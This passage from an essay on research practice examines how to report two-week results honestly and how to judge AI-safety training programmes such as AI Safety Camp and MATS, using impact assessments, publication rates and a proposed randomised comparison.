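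More papers need not mean worse science. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, analysed 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that most long-running trends continued after 2022. Of 14,484 common words, 796 became significantly more frequent after 2022, and "delve" peaked in 2024 before falling sharply. But the range of words, the variety of topics and the structure of papers showed few clear breaks. The data end before most of the surge that Contaldi found, and none of these measures can show whether a paper's findings are true.

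### Sharing a result beyond private notes

Sending a result to two or three people works well when the author still suspects a mistake. Someone who has used the same method may spot a bug in minutes, and the author can fix it before it misleads anyone. A public post makes sense once the result has passed quick checks, such as reading random outputs and running a baseline, and the author can name a group of people who might act differently because of it.

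A paper needs more evidence, and posting one has become harder. Since 21 January 2026, first-time authors on arXiv have needed an endorsement from an established author in their field (Library Learning Space, 2026), which is easier to get with a mentor. Authors who submit unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist, risk a year's suspension (CERN Courier, 2026). Since 1 October, arXiv has also limited each submitter to two new papers a month, so someone who turned every two-week sprint into a paper would exceed the limit within a year.

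A newcomer who submits to a conference hoping for expert feedback may instead get an AI-generated review, which they could have produced themselves in a few minutes. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* notes that a detector flagged 21% of the 75,800 reviews at one leading machine-learning conference in 2026 as entirely AI-generated.

### A label for a two-week result

A short label at the top of a post lets readers decide how far to trust the result before they read the rest. Here is one for the steering project, with some invented details.

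| Item | What the newcomer writes |
|---|---|
| Status | Preliminary result from a two-week practice project |
| Model | One open model with 8 billion parameters |
| Data | 294 new questions per condition, all in English |
| Seeds | No training; one answer per question, from a single random seed |
| Variants tried | Six vectors: five layers, plus one at double strength. I chose the best on separate questions |
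| Result | Admissions of doubt rose from 21% to 32% (95% interval for the rise: 4 to 18 points) |
| Comparisons | A random vector added 1 point. A plain instruction to admit doubt added 24 |
| Known problems | My first scorer missed most admissions of doubt. I fixed it and rescored everything |
| Checks not done | A second model family, a larger model, and whether the extra doubt falls on wrong answers |
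| AI help | An AI wrote most of the code. I rewrote the scorer by hand and wrote this post myself |
| What would change my mind | If doubt rises as much on right answers as on wrong ones, the vector only makes the model hedge |

A write-up can easily leave out the number of variants tried, and readers would struggle to work it out. The number matters less here because the newcomer chose the vector on separate questions. The comparisons show that the vector has an effect that a random one doesn't, but also that simply asking the model to admit doubt is a better option for anyone who wants only that.

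The last row describes a specific test for readers to run. Someone with the saved answers and an answer key could run it in an hour, and is more likely to try if the author has explained what each outcome would mean.

The label can't rescue a post whose main sentence claims too much, because people will quote the sentence without the label. Suppose the newcomer's first draft begins:

> Steering makes language models more honest about what they don't know.

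The experiment used only one model. It measured how often the model admitted doubt, which isn't the same as honesty, and the newcomer hasn't checked whether the model doubts the right answers or the wrong ones. A better version would be:

> In one 8-billion-parameter model, the best of six steering vectors raised the share of answers containing an expression of doubt from 21% to 32%. A plain instruction raised that share more, and I haven't tested whether the extra doubt appears in wrong answers.

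The title needs the same care, because many people will read nothing else. "A steering vector made one small model hedge more often" is less exciting than "Steering for honesty", but it stays accurate when someone repeats it without the rest of the post.

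## Judging a programme by its short projects

Many rapid projects come out of training programmes, and funders have to decide which programmes to support. They might judge a programme by the research it produces, how much its participants improve as researchers, or how many go on to research jobs. A programme can do well on one measure and badly on another. A team may learn a lot from a project with no publishable result, and someone may get a job mainly because a well-known mentor wrote them a good reference.

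AI Safety Camp is a useful case because its record has been assessed by outsiders and debated publicly at length. Teams work online and part-time on a project for about three months. According to *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, a project takes about a hundred hours of work, which is closer to a two-week sprint than to three months of full-time work.

### What Arb Research counted

The consultancy Arb Research estimated how many people had become researchers because of AI Safety Camp, which covers AI safety, a wider field that includes alignment. For *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, Holton and Yagudin (2024) surveyed participants from every camp and received 24 replies, about 10% of everyone who had taken part. They also looked up the careers of 101 people from three earlier online camps, because people with strong opinions are more likely to answer surveys.

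Of those 101 people, 21 had published nothing on AI before the camp and at least one thing afterwards, not counting their camp project or its follow-ups. Holton and Yagudin then excluded people with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, which left eight who had plausibly changed career because of the camp. In the survey, four of the 24 said the camp had been pivotal, and eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going.

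Holton and Yagudin settled on a conversion rate of 5–10%. With about 100 participants a year and a proposed budget of $60,000 to $300,000, each new researcher would cost between $6,000 and $60,000. They gave $12,000 to $30,000 as the middle of the range. Eight out of 101 is compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%, so chance alone could widen the full range to roughly $4,000 to $75,000. It is also uncertain whether the camp caused the career changes.

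The estimate leaves out the other two measures. Arb Research listed six alumni papers from the organisers' own funding case but didn't try to judge the quality of anyone's research. It also assumed that such a short camp probably couldn't change a researcher's long-term productivity. Someone who learned a false lesson at the camp and later published one weak paper could therefore count as a success.

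The assessment also disclosed conflicts of interest. The camp's organisers paid for it, and both of Arb's directors had attended the camp. Holton investigated independently, but the directors and organisers could comment before publication. The report names one of the directors, Gavin Leech, as a typical researcher produced by the camp.

### The dispute over papers

In January 2024 AI Safety Camp warned that it might have to close, and quoted Arb's cost estimate in its appeal for donations. A critic replied that only two of the papers on the camp's fundraising page were from after 2021. One was in a second-tier journal and the other was at a conference workshop. The critic thought this was poor output for a camp that had recently had 52 participants.

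A former participant pointed out that the page listed only eight papers. Six came from the first four years and two from the next two, or 1.5 a year followed by one a year. These numbers are too small to show a decline, and some papers from the latest camps were probably still unfinished. The organisers added that they didn't aim for selective journals and conferences, and that past camps had produced about 50 outputs, including forum posts.

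The critic knew one of those posts well because it built on the critic's work. They judged it slightly weaker than a post of their own that had taken nine person-weeks and wasn't quite good enough to publish. They guessed that the camp's post had taken 24 person-weeks, but a team member put the figure at 12 to 15 and said the team were beginners who had learned a lot. The post may well have been both mediocre research and good training, but one reader's opinion of it is very little evidence about the other 49.

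A grant-maker assessed the camp's plans instead of its papers. He was unexcited by almost all the projects and project leaders proposed for one edition, and thought the leaders were markedly worse than in earlier years, so he didn't want to rely on the camp's past record. An organiser answered that this was one person's opinion and other people would probably disagree about which projects were good. The low agreement between researchers in TASTE partly supports her, although an overall opinion of a long list should be less noisy than an opinion of one proposal.

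### When a few people account for most of the value

The critic also objected to counting researchers at all. A few people or projects account for most research impact, so the critic wanted to measure the total value of alumni's research instead.

The camp's follow-on grants have this pattern. In its appeal for the 2026 edition, AI Safety Camp listed about $1.4 million in grants to 11 projects that had started at the camp. Three of the projects received 83% of the money. But grants only show what funders liked, and the critic thought the argument behind one of those three projects was very probably unsound.

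Total value is a better measure in principle, but it is much noisier. Suppose one new researcher in 50 does as much valuable work as the other 49 combined. A camp that produces eight new researchers has only a 15% chance of producing one like that, so two equally good camps can easily have very different records.

It is also hard to know what the most successful alumni would have done without the camp. Holton and Yagudin considered Lucius Bushnaq the most impactful of the people who called it pivotal. He thinks that without it he would probably have started working in AI safety at least a year later, and possibly never. His estimate is useful evidence, but nobody can check it.

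Even whether a job counts as a success depends on what people value. AI Safety Camp lists 43 jobs that alumni have taken in AI safety, including one at OpenAI, but its organisers consider positions at OpenAI harmful on balance. *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, which draws on interviews with participants and mentors, counts it as a success when someone attends and decides that alignment research isn't for them, though that person would be a failure if success were measured by the number of new researchers.

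### The 2025 projects

AI Safety Camp received 405 applications for its 2025 edition, which had 32 projects. It published summaries of the results, which vary widely.

One team tested probes that detect deception and submitted a workshop paper after about six weeks. Apollo Research produced a paper with a matching result at about the same time, which makes the team's main finding more credible. Another team found that GPT-2 relied heavily on punctuation in several layers, a DeepSeek model in only one, and Google's Gemma in none, so testing GPT-2 alone would have misled the team.

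Other teams had less to report. One studied the information that sparse autoencoders miss, got stuck training a tool it needed, and ended by proposing a specific next experiment. A team of 23 people studied models that process sequences of numbers and called its results preliminary. Another found small correlations between brain recordings and GPT-2's activations, and said it needed more experiments to verify them. These summaries are reasonably honest about the work being unfinished, though the teams wrote them themselves.

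Some projects weren't research. One team spent three months handing out flyers about AI risk in San Francisco, so its lack of papers is no evidence that it failed.

The camp says that its 2025 projects led to papers, grants and full-time jobs, but the summaries don't give a rate for any of these outcomes. The 2024 edition had 26 projects, and the camp's later list of follow-on grants includes two of them, with $10,000 each. That means roughly 8% of the projects received a follow-on grant, but this figure leaves out teams that continued without one.

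There doesn't seem to be a newer outside assessment. Chris Leong, who led a project in the 2025 edition of AI Safety Camp, wanted the camp to filter projects more, because newcomers can't be expected to judge which directions are worthwhile. An organiser replied that every project already had to explain how it would help. In its next appeal, the camp said it would examine applicants' research assumptions more rigorously, partly to help participants develop better research intuitions.

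### A programme that selects heavily

MATS is much harder to get into. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme, and about 120 received offers. Fellows spend 12 weeks on research with a mentor, so their results aren't direct evidence about two-week projects.

MATS reports that its 446 fellows have co-authored more than 150 papers and that about 80% of alumni work in AI safety or security. These figures look far better than the camp's, but such rates depend on what counts as success. MATS found that 75% of the 36 fellows who continued their research in a 2024 extension phase had published their results in some form, including forum posts and code. Conferences had accepted work from 57% of those who published, or about 43% of the whole group.

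Publication counts also depend on the date of the count. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* gives the number of fellows in each cohort with at least one publication.

| Cohort | Main programme only | Continued into the extension |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| 6 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| 7 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
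| 8 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |
| 9 | 12 of 87 (14%) | No figure |

Cohort 9's poor results are hard to compare with cohort 6's because its fellows had had only about six months to publish, compared with about two years for cohort 6. In every cohort with figures for both groups, fellows who continued were more likely to have published than those who did not. Extra time on a project probably helps, but people whose research is going well are also more likely to apply to continue and to get funding.

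Surveys are also limited, because many alumni don't answer them. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports that 78% of respondents were working on alignment, but only 46% of alumni replied. The share of all alumni working on alignment could therefore be anywhere from 36%, if none of those who didn't reply were doing so, to 90%, if all of them were.

When MATS surveyed alumni in 2025 about how the programme had helped them, the most common answer was better research or technical skills, with 32 mentions. But a stronger CV, professional connections and a mentor's reference together had 75 mentions. A programme could therefore place many people in jobs without making them much better at research.

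### Lighter programmes

In a comment on Holton and Yagudin's assessment, Ryan Kidd of MATS said that MATS mainly speeds up people who might have entered the field anyway. The camp's organisers say they want to reach people whom MATS would miss. One alumnus guessed that the camp cost about a fiftieth as much as MATS and had less effect on each participant, but thought it was worth running at that price. Some alumni attended both programmes. One started at the camp, went on to MATS and then received a grant for independent research, so both programmes could count him as a success.

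Apart Research's hackathons and BlueDot Impact's project course take even less time. Apart's hundreds of reports show that its events get people to finish something, but not how many reports were correct or how many projects continued. A weekend event would be doing well if even a small share of its projects continued.

BlueDot said in April 2026 that it had made 77 small grants worth over $50,000 in total, mostly to course participants and facilitators. Most of the grants paid for computing. These figures don't give a follow-up rate either, because some of the money may have paid for the original projects and BlueDot didn't say how many projects were eligible. It has also published excerpts from the best projects of its January 2026 course, including Wiryadi's, but not from a typical sample.

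### Ready-made problems

Some people criticise beginners' interpretability projects for being too easy. Many of these projects come from a list of open problems that Nanda published. One critic suspected that these problems were easier than looking for observations that would test a theory of how neural networks work. Someone who knew such projects replied that they were often meant for training. In older sciences, students may spend years learning from toy problems that no serious researcher would work on.

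The critic conceded that perhaps nobody had compared the two kinds of problem, and that they overlap. The reply is convincing as long as nobody then counts the projects as research output. A shared list even helps with training, because if ten people attempt the same problem, a mentor can compare their decisions directly. That is almost impossible when everyone chooses a different problem.

### Who gets in and what disappears

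A programme can have an impressive record without helping anyone, if it admits people who would have succeeded anyway. MATS's own data suggest this is a serious concern, because success was to some extent predictable before the programme began. Its analysts used information from application forms to predict which fellows would publish. Given one fellow who later published and one who didn't, their model ranked the first higher about three times in four. They tested the model on the same small groups they had built it from, so the real accuracy is probably lower.

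Lighter programmes select people too. Ang (2026) writes in *Is the AGI strategy course right for you?* that BlueDot rejects more than half of the applicants to its strategy course and looks for people who are already taking action. These people would probably have kept going without the course. When MATS asked one group of fellows what they might have done otherwise, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13% said independent alignment research with one.

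Unpublished projects also bias the record. A team that gives up in its second week often writes nothing, so anyone who judges a programme by its posts will see too few failures. That makes the research look better than it was, but it can make the training look worse, because some of the people who gave up will have learned something useful.

One way to reduce selection bias is to compare applicants who barely got in with applicants who barely missed out. Staff at ARENA, a course in technical skills for alignment research, tried this and found that attending made a difference. They haven't published the analysis, and they point out that having ARENA on a CV could explain the effect.

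They mentioned it in a discussion with someone who believed that four short research sprints would help people more than ARENA's course. Both sides agreed that this question was central and would be hard to answer.

### A fair comparison of short and long projects

A programme could test the value of short projects by admitting people in the usual way, then randomly assigning half of them to do six two-week projects and the other half to do one twelve-week project. Both groups would have the same mentors, hours of mentoring and computing budget. The two groups would then be about equally talented, and the organisers would know about every project, including the failures.

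Afterwards, everyone would work alone on a new problem. A two-week test would favour people who had just practised two-week projects, and a twelve-week test would favour the others, so about five weeks seems fair. Experienced researchers would grade the decisions and the write-up without knowing which group the person had been in. The analysis would have to include people who dropped out, or the format that drove away more weak participants would look better.

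The study could also measure false lessons. At the end of the twelve weeks, each participant would write down what they now believed about the ideas and methods they had tried, and give a probability for each belief. Other researchers would then rerun a random sample of the experiments with more data. If the people who did six projects were confident and wrong much more often, that would be a serious drawback of working quickly, even if they had become faster at running experiments.

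The number of participants needed depends heavily on the outcome and the graders. The table assumes the usual 5% false alarm rate and 80% power. It also assumes a correlation of 0.4 between two graders' scores for the same work, which is a guess.

| Difference to detect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Half a standard deviation in research quality, with perfect graders | 63 |
| The same, with three graders per person | 94 |
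| The same, with one grader per person | 157 |
| 60% against 70% in research jobs | about 356 |

Two cohorts the size of MATS's would be enough for a study with three graders, but a study comparing job rates would need six cohorts. Grading 188 people three times would take almost 1,900 hours, or about a year of one person's work, if each grading took 3.35 hours, the average in Bai and colleagues' study.

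Programmes may have good reasons to refuse random assignment. Mentors want a say in which projects they supervise, and participants who need a paper for a job application may object to six small projects. The strict version would also be an unfair test of Nanda's advice, because he tells people to continue a sprint that is going really well, but a third group could follow that rule. Random assignment is at least possible in research, since Si and colleagues persuaded researchers to carry out ideas they hadn't chosen.

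A programme that can't do any of this could still publish a list of every project it started, including the abandoned ones, and pay an outsider to check ten at random. At 3.35 hours per project, the checks would take less than a week.
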